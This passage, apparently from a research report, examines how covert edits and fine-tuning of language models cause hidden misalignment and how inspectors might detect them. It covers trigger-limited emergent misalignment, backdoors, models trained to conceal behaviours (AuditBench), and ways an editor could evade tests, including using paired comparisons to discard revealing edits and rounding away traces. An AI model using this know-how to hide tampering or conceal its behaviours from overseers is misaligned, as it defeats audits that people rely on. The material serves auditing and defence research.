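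Finding no spread is much weaker evidence, even in a large model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them normal and 20 per cent fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. For a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were. The harm spread well beyond recipes, but only in conversations about fish or the sea.

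The same thing happened with insecure code. When up to 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent. With the 90 per cent mixture, it rose to 25.0 per cent when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Training on harmless conversation after the insecure code left a similar trigger, even with 10,000 examples. An editor needs no special skill to hide the spread this way, since mixing in normal data is standard practice. An observer who doesn't know what the harmful examples had in common would have to find the trigger by luck.

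Most of these experiments also used plainly harmful training data, such as sabotaged code or dangerous advice. Examples that steer customers towards one company's decent but overpriced printers suggest a salesperson more than a villain. If fine-tuning strengthens the character that the examples imply, the office assistant might become pushier about everything the company sells. The standard questions would not detect this change, because the assistant would not give answers such as praise for a dictator.

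## How collateral damage is measured, and what the tests miss

When researchers say that an edit had no side effects, they mean that the tests they ran showed no clear difference. How much damage this rules out depends on how many questions they asked, whether the unedited model answered the same ones, and whether any question tested what the edit had changed. A handful of benchmark scores can rule out a collapse in performance, but usually not a loss of two or three points.

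### What 1,000 questions can detect

Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of all questions of some kind correctly. Its score on a random sample of $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.05 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the scores must be about 4 points apart. Roughly the same limit applies to someone who has the edited office assistant but only a published score for the original. A fall from 70 to 68 per cent would look like noise. To detect a fall of that size four times in five, they would need about 8,200 questions for each model.

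Adding more benchmarks makes false alarms more likely. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one of twenty independent benchmarks will give one 64 per cent of the time on an unedited model. Correcting for this increases the gap needed for an alarm on any one benchmark from 4 points to about 6.

A reference copy makes the same 1,000 questions far more informative, because the observer can put each question to both models. Suppose 30 answers turn from right to wrong and 10 turn from wrong to right, again a drop of 2 points. McNemar's test leaves out the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong, and compares the other 40 with tosses of a fair coin:

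$$z = \frac{30-10}{\sqrt{30+10}} \approx 3.2$$

A fair coin would give a split this uneven about twice in a thousand tries. Much of the noise in the separate scores came from which questions were sampled, and pairing removes that noise.

If an edit turns 20 answers on a 1,000-question test wrong and 20 right, the best estimate is that accuracy hasn't changed, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.2. If 100 turn each way, the total score also stays the same, even though a fifth of the answers have changed between right and wrong, so recording only the totals would miss the change. Some answers will change between runs even without an edit if the model picks its words partly at random, so the right comparison is with the number that change between two runs of the unedited model.

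In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its own weights and had it look for an edit that would improve its answers to mathematics problems, without any training. One edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. This gain was significant in a paired test, but two independent scores would have had to differ by at least 2.2 points to be significant.

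The problems had to be new because a test used to choose among edits tends to understate the damage done by the chosen one. Suppose an editor tries 20 edits, each of which truly lowers the score by 2 points, and checks each with 1,000 paired questions, giving a standard error of about 0.6 points. On average, the best-looking edit will appear to lower the score by only about 0.8 points, and the editor could report that figure in good faith.

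### Changes that few prompts trigger

All of this assumes that the change affects a fair share of the test questions. If it appears on one prompt in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss it is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

If an edit causes a visible change in about one in 10,000 prompts, testers would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, and they would still have to recognise it. An assistant that handles a million conversations a day would show the same change about 100 times a day.

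Benchmarks are not random samples of conversations, either. A school mathematics test has no questions about buying printers, so even a million such questions would not reveal a bias towards one company's printers. Choosing the right subject helps much more than adding questions, but the observer first has to think of asking about office equipment. Similarly, only questions about fish or the sea exposed the model trained on poisonous fish recipes.

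### A small edit with a large effect

Small edits can have very large effects, so the number of changed weights doesn't limit what a test might have missed. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, without any training. They call this kind of editing weight-space programming. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

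The small model had been getting stuck. On 93 per cent of the problems it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and after the edit it did so on 33 per cent. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked through the logs to see how Astra had done it. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, in which one text made progress and the other went round in circles. The difference between their average activations gave a loop direction $u$, of length 1. Astra then took the output matrices of the perceptrons in two layers and changed 64 columns in each:

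$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - 6\,(u^{\top}w_j)\,u$$

The edit subtracts the component along $u$ six times, which reverses it, so a column that used to add 1 unit along $u$ now adds −5. Subtracting it once would only remove it, as in the edit that removes refusal. The change to each matrix is rank-one.

Barry noticed that choosing the columns and their strengths is a standard optimisation problem. If $h_t$ is the perceptron's internal activation at token $t$, and $v$ lists the strengths, the task is to

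$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{(looping tokens)}, \qquad |v\cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive tokens)}$$

The first condition requires a strong push away from looping, and the second limits how much the edit disturbs text that was going well. No $v$ met every condition, so Barry had to allow some violations. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's, and scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's in the same test.

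Far fewer weights can be enough. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, training as few as 140 weights raised the score from 15.4 per cent to at least 39.0 per cent. The largest gradients fell on parts of the activations that were almost constant, so an edit there worked like a steering vector stored in a bias.

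Critics objected to calling this an improvement in mathematics. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reported an audit in which configuration changes recovered much of the performance. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reported an independent re-run in which the unedited model already scored 44 to 52 per cent with its long "thinking" mode switched off, which is the default. Goedecke (2026) argued in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have found the same fix by ordinary steering methods. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra had only one attempt at each budget of test runs. It reached 48.1 per cent with 50 runs but only 14.1 per cent with 25.

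These criticisms are largely right about mathematics, because the model already had the ability and the edit removed an obstacle to using it. But a small edit can still have a large effect, since changing a few thousandths of a per cent of the weights can determine whether a model finishes most of its answers. The edit also tripled the model's score on a test of following instructions, which nobody had asked Astra to improve.

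The case also shows how much a result depends on test settings. When Syed reproduced Astra's edit, it scored 52.1 per cent with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 6.7 per cent with a limit of 4,096. A tester who chose the shorter limit to save money might have concluded that the edit hardly worked.

### Three controls

When a test finds a difference, any disturbance of the weights might have caused it. Researchers can check for this by making a random edit of equal size. In Astra's experiments, removing the loop direction from every column in both layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 per cent, while an edit along a random direction gave 12.5 per cent. Syed trained 1,398 weights at random positions and got 16.3 per cent, barely above the unedited model's 15.4. So the improvement depended on which weights the editor chose.

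The same comparison applies to collateral damage. If an edit that favours one company's printers makes the assistant less honest about other subjects, and random edits do so just as much, the loss of honesty isn't evidence about how the network represents values. One random edit isn't enough for this comparison, because its effect might be unusual. With 19 random edits, a deliberate edit that was no different from them would have a one in twenty chance of doing the most damage.

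"Equal size" is also ambiguous. Two edits can change the same number of weights by the same total amount and still differ greatly in effect, because ordinary text activates some directions in activation space much more strongly than others. A random edit will often fall mainly along directions that such text barely activates. Matching the two edits by how much they change the layer's output on ordinary text may be fairer.

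Fine-tuning also needs a control copy trained on the same prompts with good answers, similar to the secure-code copies in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Any difference between the two copies must come from the answers, though not necessarily from their bias. If the office assistant's biased answers were also longer or more enthusiastic than the honest ones, the control would not separate the effects of length or enthusiasm from those of favouritism.

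Researchers also need cases in which a shortcut and the intended change lead to different answers. Ji's workshop dilemmas with small gaps were such cases, and they exposed networks that had only swapped one question for another. On Qwen, either stopping repetition or improving mathematics would raise the score, so Takehi and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. Astra's edits raised Gemma's score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. For the office assistant, a useful case would be a user who needs something that the favoured company sells only at an absurd price.

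### Eight behaviours instead of one score

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues used several of these precautions in EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 edited models, and dropped any test item on the same subject as the training data. Twelve of the datasets had a control version with the same prompts but good answers. Models trained on the controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the test prompts themselves were not causing it.

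If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, EMERGE reports the rise as a share of the room that was left:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60 to 77 per cent gives 0.425. The researchers measured ability separately, with tests of school science, school mathematics and instruction-following. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets, and its last two columns show changes in percentage points.

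| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Ability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
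| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Changes in ability were a poor guide to misalignment. Five of the seven models that became misaligned changed by less than two points in ability, and Gemma 4 became considerably more deceptive while its ability and coherence stayed almost the same. These results count against the self-revealing claim. However, most of the others gave far fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning, which a user might well notice. Domingues and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a sign of misalignment, since the two did not consistently rise together.

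The researchers also asked every edited model the eight standard questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Scores on these questions tracked the average shift across behaviours fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but did not show which kind of misalignment had occurred. Among 1,317 pairs of edited models with identical scores, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. That behaviour was usually deception. Training on insecure code and training on one set of wrong mathematics both gave a score of zero on the standard questions, averaged over the models, yet the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

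Qwen 3.8 appears immune to side effects, but this may be because fine-tuning affected it less than other models. Most of its layers carry information between tokens with a mechanism other than attention, and the adapters didn't modify that mechanism. A finding of no side effects means little unless the edit also had its intended effect.

Each of the 104 combinations had only one training run. Two language models did the judging, and one person checked a sample. None of the eight behaviours involves favouring one company's products.

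### Testing between the questions

A benchmark samples a model's behaviour at particular prompts. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested inputs near such prompts. They added random noise to the tokens' starting vectors, or embeddings, in prompts about facts, ran the same noisy input through the edited and unedited models, and measured the cosine between the two models' vectors at the last token.

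After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.6 per cent of the time, but its score on similar subjects had fallen from 78.7 to 70.1. The average cosine was only 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees. On Llama 3 it was 0.83 for the noisy inputs and 0.74 for ordinary prompts related to the edited facts, so the noise was not the only cause. Adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on noisy inputs raised the cosine by less than 0.02 on both models.

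This shows large changes inside the models, but not necessarily damage. The noisy inputs don't correspond to actual text, and later steps may ignore some of the directions in which the vectors moved. The study compared editing methods with one another but not with random edits, so it's unclear how much drift any change of that size would cause. The measurement also requires the unedited model for comparison.

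Another way to avoid gaps in a test is to train a model only on a known set of facts. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained 31-million-parameter transformers on artificial facts, such as "relation 2 of subject 125 has the value 48". One model learned six such facts about each of 120,000 subjects, with about 95 per cent accuracy. No two kinds of entity shared a token, so accidental overlap in wording could not cause a change in an answer.

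Changing one fact, or making the same change to ten, left the rest of the model's knowledge almost intact. But when Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned the model to give the same value of one relation for every subject, its accuracy on everything else fell to between 70 and 80 per cent. This surprised them, because the model could have kept all its knowledge and just learned a new output for that relation. A priority affects answers about every subject, which makes it more like a whole relation than a single fact, so the result favours the weak form of the self-revealing claim. However, they had chosen the number of facts to fill the model roughly to capacity, and a network with room to spare might have lost less accuracy.

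Knowing all the data also makes it easy to construct cases that expose a shortcut. In a second model, one relation always had the same value as another, so a thorough edit to the first should change both. ROME changed the first every time, but changed the second in only about 90 per cent of cases. A third model learned chains of facts, such as where a person works, where that employer is and where the person therefore lives. Editing the workplace almost never changed the home. Testing only the edited relation would have shown complete success in both models.

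### Scoring edits made by AI agents

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, turned weight-space programming into a benchmark of 42 tasks for AI agents. The agents may analyse a network's weights, but they can't train it and can run it very little or not at all. The score for a task is

$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-2.23\,D}\,(1 - 0.1\,u)\left(1 - 0.1\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{budget}}}\right)$$

$S^{+}$ measures success on a scale from 0 to 1. $D$ is the drop in scores on tests of other abilities, such as MMLU, and counts as zero if those scores rise. The last two factors each reduce the overall score by up to 10 per cent, one for a large edit and the other for heavy computation.

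The collateral penalty removes 20 per cent of the score for each 10-point drop in general ability, and it compounds. A complete repair that lowers general ability by 30 points therefore keeps 51 per cent of its score, slightly more than a harmless repair that achieves half the goal. A 2-point drop removes only about 4 per cent. This may be a sensible trade-off when fixing a broken model, but a benchmark for covert edits would have to penalise small, detectable losses much more heavily.

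The table gives results for two of the five groups of tasks. In the 13 repair tasks, agents had to fix faults such as repetition and sycophancy. Another five tasks mixed difficult edits with impossible ones, which would require knowledge the network never had. Agents were supposed to recognise the impossible edits and leave the weights alone.

| Agent | Repair | Recognising impossible edits | Runs set to zero by the audit |
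|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.571 (9 tasks) | 0.260 | 7 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.492 | 11 of 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 | 1 of 77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | 0.491 | 7 of 78 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.187 | 0.181 | 13 of 42 |

GPT-6.1-sol's repair score is not comparable with the others because the model skipped the four tasks about reasoning loops. Those tasks were the hardest for the other models, and only Opus and Sonnet scored above zero on any of them. On impossible edits, the three Claude models did about as well as guessing. The other two models did worse, perhaps partly because runs that failed the audit or produced no valid answer scored zero. Nobody had yet reviewed the runs that failed the audit, so all the scores are minimums.

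Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents mostly could not repair language models without damaging other abilities. This gives some support to the weak form of the self-revealing claim, but the rules made clean edits unusually hard to find. They forbade gradients, which a real tamperer could use, and no agent's repair came close to one fitted with them.

The experiments by Fan and colleagues also did not allow gradients, but they let the editing model run up to 20 batches of practice problems with and without its edit. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero, despite its test results. The 27-billion-parameter model withdrew a failing edit in its first session and kept one that its tests supported in its second. An observer with a reference copy can use a paired comparison to catch a 2-point drop, but an editor can use the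 same comparison to find the drop first and discard the edits that cause it.

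## What an edit leaves behind in weights and activations

An edit that lowers no test scores may still leave a recognisable pattern in the weights. Whether an inspector can find it depends largely on what they have besides the suspect weights. With nothing else, they must judge which patterns look unnatural. If they also have the original weights, they can subtract them from the suspect ones, and if they have a collection of known edits, they can train a program to recognise similar ones.

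### With only the suspect weights

Rank-one edits can stand out because every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. Singular value decomposition finds these pieces and sorts them by strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,a_i b_i^{\top}$$

The $a_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $b_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$, listed from largest to smallest, give the strength of each rank-one piece. A ROME edit adds another such piece. If it is much stronger than the existing ones, it appears almost unchanged as the first term in the decomposition of the edited matrix.

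Random matrix theory gives an idea of how strong an edit must be to stand out in a weight matrix. In an $n \times n$ matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$, the largest singular value is about $2s\sqrt n$. A rank-one edit begins to stand out when its own singular value passes $s\sqrt n$, which is only $1/\sqrt n$ of the matrix's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), or 1/64 for a matrix 4,096 wide. When the edit is three times as strong as that threshold, the edited matrix's largest singular value is about $3.3s\sqrt n$, and its top singular vectors have a cosine of about 0.94 with those of the edit. An edit below the threshold leaves hardly any trace in the top singular values and vectors. Trained matrices aren't random, though, and their own strong singular components can mask an edit or mix with it.

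Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, compared ROME's updates with the strongest components of the edited matrices. In GPT-2 XL the first component was almost parallel to the update, with a cosine of 0.98. The cosine was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over the first few components. Editing also left a cruder sign in the two GPT models. More than 80 per cent of the rows in ROME's update point the same way, so adding it makes the rows of the matrix more alike and the edited layer looks quite different from its neighbours. This sign is absent in Llama 3, where about half the update's rows point each way.

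If the strongest pieces contain the edit, deleting them should undo it. The table shows how often this restored the original model's next token when the researchers deleted the number of pieces that worked best. MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several matrices, so the researchers deleted that many pieces from each changed matrix.

| Editing method | Model | Pieces deleted | Original answer restored (%) |
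|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Qwen 2.5 | 13 | 62.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral | 54 | 74.8 |
| MEMIT | Qwen 2.5 | 33 | 54.9 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 2,162 | 64 |

Deleting 15 components of the edited matrix in ROME-edited copies of Llama 3 did not lower their scores on six language tasks. Deleting 2,162, as with AlphaEdit, is far more drastic, since a matrix of that width has at most 4,096. AlphaEdit's projection probably explains the larger number, because it makes the edit less prominent in the matrix.

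This repair doesn't require the original weights, but it requires knowledge that an inspector may lack. Youssef and colleagues assumed the inspector knows which matrices the editor changed. They also found the best number of pieces by checking against the original answers.

The same deletions can help show whether a matrix has been edited. The researchers deleted from 0 to 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave to each of 100 Wikipedia passages. Edited copies of GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 continuations per passage, and the unedited model gave 1.37. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how often the test would flag an unedited model by mistake.

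### Traces of the arithmetic

The way a computer rounds numbers can also reveal an edit. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (November 2026), Aluguvelly planted faults in two small models that answer questions about images, then asked GPT-6 Astra to repair them. The clean weights were 16-bit numbers stored in 32 bits each, so the last 16 bits of each were zero. Multiplying a row of weights by a constant put nonzero values in those bits. Astra detected this unprompted, and in 13 of 14 sessions it restored every rescaled weight to its exact original value.

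Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, which left the models' answers to the test questions unchanged. After the rounding, Astra made no edit to one model in five of six sessions. On the other model, where the constants were larger, it often found rescaled rows but never the noise that Aluguvelly had planted elsewhere. Saving an edited model in its original 16-bit format removes this evidence, even if nobody intends to hide the edit.

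Rescaling a row leaves a fainter trace that remains after rounding, because some values are skipped. For example, multiplying the whole numbers from 1 to 7 by 1.4 and rounding gives 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which skips 2, 5 and 9. In the same way, a rescaled row can leave unused up to 22 of the 128 different fractions that the 16-bit format allows. No row of the first model's public version left any unused. On six copies of that model, a score based on these fractions ranked a rescaled row above a clean one at least 99.2 per cent of the time.

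Astra seldom used this evidence until a sentence in the prompt suggested it. With the hint, it also raised false alarms, editing all six undamaged models it received. The pattern appears only when one constant multiplies a whole row. Aluguvelly found that the statistic did no better than chance at detecting a rank-one update of the same size, so it would probably miss a ROME edit or the removal of a refusal direction.

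### With a reference copy

An inspector who has the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones and doesn't have to judge what looks natural. If the only change is a ROME edit, the difference is exactly the update $\Delta$, and the inspector can start working out what it does.

ROME's formula makes it easy to recover the direction of the edited key from $\Delta$. The row vector of $\Delta$ is a multiple of $C^{-1}k_*$, so multiplying it by the covariance $C$ gives a multiple of $k_*$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the row was (0.1, 0.9) and $C$ had 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The product is (0.9, 0.9), which points the same way as the key (1, 1).

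Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extended this to MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For MEMIT, the rank of the difference generally equals the number of edited facts, and the rows of $\Delta C$ lie in the space that the edited keys span. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, a candidate subject with key $k$ gets the score

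$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V^{\top}k\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the key lies almost entirely in the edited space. The researchers then compared how uncertain each model was about the next token when the subject appeared in different sentences. An edit makes the model unusually certain after the sentence used for the edit. On Llama 3, the method recovered more than 99 per cent of the edited subjects, and the sentences it recovered had a semantic similarity of 88 per cent to the real ones.

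AlphaEdit's updates are hard to find inside an edited matrix, but subtraction exposes them. This approach requires the covariance, the name of the editing method and a list of candidates that includes the right subject. An inspector can easily list people or landmarks, but would have trouble compiling a list of keys to test for a priority such as "favour the company", because it has no fixed name.

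### Fine-tuned models and their differences

Fine-tuning has no such formula and may change every matrix. But the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning often has a few dominant directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that these directions often correspond to newly learned behaviour. Their monitor takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer and records the range of cosines between each direction and the model's activations during ordinary use. If a later input produces a cosine outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and widens the range.

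False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next one has at most a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. So with $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$.

The researchers tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which make them comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They also tested models that developers had trained to forget certain subjects, such as the plot of *Harry Potter*. The table gives the range across models, or the average where there was one type of trigger.

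| Type of fine-tuning | Relevant conversations flagged (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank adapters | 66.7–100 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 56.4–98.6 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Backdoor, poisoned human feedback | 99.8 | 0.70 |
| Forgotten subjects | 36.2–95.4 | 0.74–1.79 |

These rates apply when someone uses the trigger or asks about the forgotten subject. Until then the monitor has nothing to flag, so its success doesn't mean an inspector could find a backdoor before release. Reliable detection also depends on the subtraction. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

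They also looked for unknown changes in ordinary open models by reading the conversations that produced the most extreme values. For OLMo and Llama, many of these conversations were about marketing strategies. OLMo's also included many requests for image-generation prompts, and its published training data does contain such material. Someone inspecting the office assistant might therefore find marketing conversations among the extremes even if nobody had tampered with the model.

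Reading the directions as words is also risky. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined adapters trained on a text game about household tasks and translated their strongest directions into vocabulary words. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one combination of layer, direction and sign, so the words did not identify a particular adapter. An inspector who searches hundreds of directions and finds "printer" near the top of one may therefore have learned very little.

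### Getting a model to reveal its hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (2026) is a more demanding test. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit to it. In one behaviour, quite similar to the office assistant's bias, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method meant to separate a behaviour from the training that hides it. The method keeps only the strongest component of each weight difference and adds it back to the base model. The resulting model answers 15 questions that invite it to confess to an unusual trait. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right.

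The method succeeded 85 to 98 per cent of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18 to 38 per cent of the time on models that learned from example conversations. Before being trained not to confess, the document-trained models admitted to their behaviours 59 per cent of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5 per cent, so the latter may never have been able to describe what they do. Success therefore seems to depend partly on how the editor taught the behaviour, and an editor who wanted to favour one company's printers would probably use example conversations.

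The method's rationale is that the strongest piece contains the behaviour and weaker pieces contain the denial. The results fit this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. The method worked poorly on a model with 52 hidden biases. The investigator identified none of them with one piece per matrix and three of them with two or three pieces. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that another method, which amplifies differences between two models' next-token scores, performed equally well overall. That method can use the same model with a safety prompt as its reference, so it doesn't require the original weights.

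*Diff Mining* (2026) describes the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between two models' activations on a reference text. The average can help identify tokens related to the fine-tuning, and adding it to the activations can bring out the learned behaviour. This can work because narrow fine-tuning may shift activations even on unrelated text.

An inspector who suspects a particular behaviour can also try to bring it out by training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's weights on the suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour showed it more readily afterwards than those that did not. This difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen 3. It disappeared when too many of the weights were trained, presumably because any model can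 learn the behaviour that way.

### With a collection of known edits

An inspector can also make many edits with known contents and train a program on them to identify what an edit contains. Youssef and colleagues used this kind of training in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* to infer the false answer that an editor had inserted. The common mask that reversed unseen ROME edits also came from this kind of training.

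Researchers made 600 single edits to a model and put each edited matrix into it in turn. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so only the matrix varied. They then trained one layer of the model to output the false answer introduced by each edit. For example, if an edit placed the Hellenic Army's headquarters in Glasgow, the model should output "Glasgow" without seeing any question about the army.

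On new ROME edits, this method gave the right answer 99.4 per cent of the time for GPT-2 XL, 97.6 for GPT-J, 96.5 for Llama 3 and 91.2 for Qwen 2.5. Accuracy was still at least 87 per cent on types of fact missing from the training set. For MEND, in which a separate trained network computes the edit, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. For MEMIT it was 91 per cent on Qwen 2.5 and 66 per cent on Mistral, and for AlphaEdit it was below 3 per cent on both models tested. Youssef and colleagues say the method works mainly because the edits make the false answer far too prominent, which AlphaEdit avoids.

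The method was trained only on edited matrices, so it identifies the answer in an edited matrix and was not designed to recognise an unedited one. Earlier detectors classified a model's internal states or output probabilities, and Youssef and colleagues point out in *Position* that an inspector would have to supply the facts to check. Those detectors also struggled with edits computed by trained networks, especially when the test facts differed from the training facts.

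Known examples can also help to classify fine-tuning. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares an unknown weight difference with the differences produced by training models to comply with harmful requests and by training models on other material, without running the suspect model. In one matched test, a harmful update scored higher than a harmless one 99.1 per cent of the time. This method indicates what kind of change someone made, which is more informative than detecting a change. It requires a trusted base model and a set of examples of the right kind, so someone looking for commercial favouritism would have to build a new set.

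### Models that describe weight changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. They first created thousands of fine-tuned copies $M_i$ with known descriptions $y_i$, then found a single adapter $A$ that minimised

$$L(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}\big(M_i + A,\; q,\; y_i\big)$$

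where $q$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and the loss is low when the combined model gives the right description. An inspector can then add $A$ to a new fine-tuned copy of the same base model and ask the question.

In the main test, each copy brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a particular code. On 100 unseen copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale of similarity to the real topic. When another model guessed the topic from the same copies' answers to 20 ordinary questions, it scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training.

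The adapter could not find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained another version to report the three-digit trigger code, and it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest, partly as speculation, that finding a trigger may be like reversing a hash, while finding the behaviour only requires setting it off. The adapters also failed on unfamiliar kinds of change. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 at describing news stories that a model had learned, while asking the model without an adapter scored 1.00.

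*LoRAcles* describes language models that read an adapter's weights and answer questions about them. They learned from up to 100,000 adapters, each trained on a small set of ordinary documents. This larger and more varied collection seems to have helped, since LoRAcles can describe several kinds of behaviour missing from their training. They gave the best results to date on AuditBench and were the first tool with some success at naming backdoor triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. However, their answers include made-up claims and cover only the most prominent changes.

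ceselder's released *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* reads the strongest directions of an adapter for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and predicts the resulting behaviour in one sentence. It produced six answers for each AuditBench model. At least one was right for 48.2 per cent of the models, but only 13.1 per cent of all the answers were right. An inspector without the answer key would have to test each answer on the model to find out whether it was right.

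### From a changed weight to a changed value

A mismatched hash or a nonzero difference from the original weights shows that the weights changed. Identifying a change in the model's values is much harder, and few of these experiments attempted it. Recovering "Glasgow" from a matrix reveals a false fact rather than a value, and most of the backdoor experiments concerned obedience to a trigger. The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* come closest to values, but the paper notes that models with one deliberately implanted behaviour may be easier to audit than models whose problems have more diffuse origins.

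The office assistant would be a difficult case because its developer probably started from a public model and trained it on customer service, product information and a friendly tone. Subtracting the public model would leave all of these changes mixed together, and favouritism might be a small part of them. A method that reports only the most prominent change would probably describe the customer service training. A copy saved just before the suspected edit would be far more useful than the public model, because subtracting it would leave little besides that edit.

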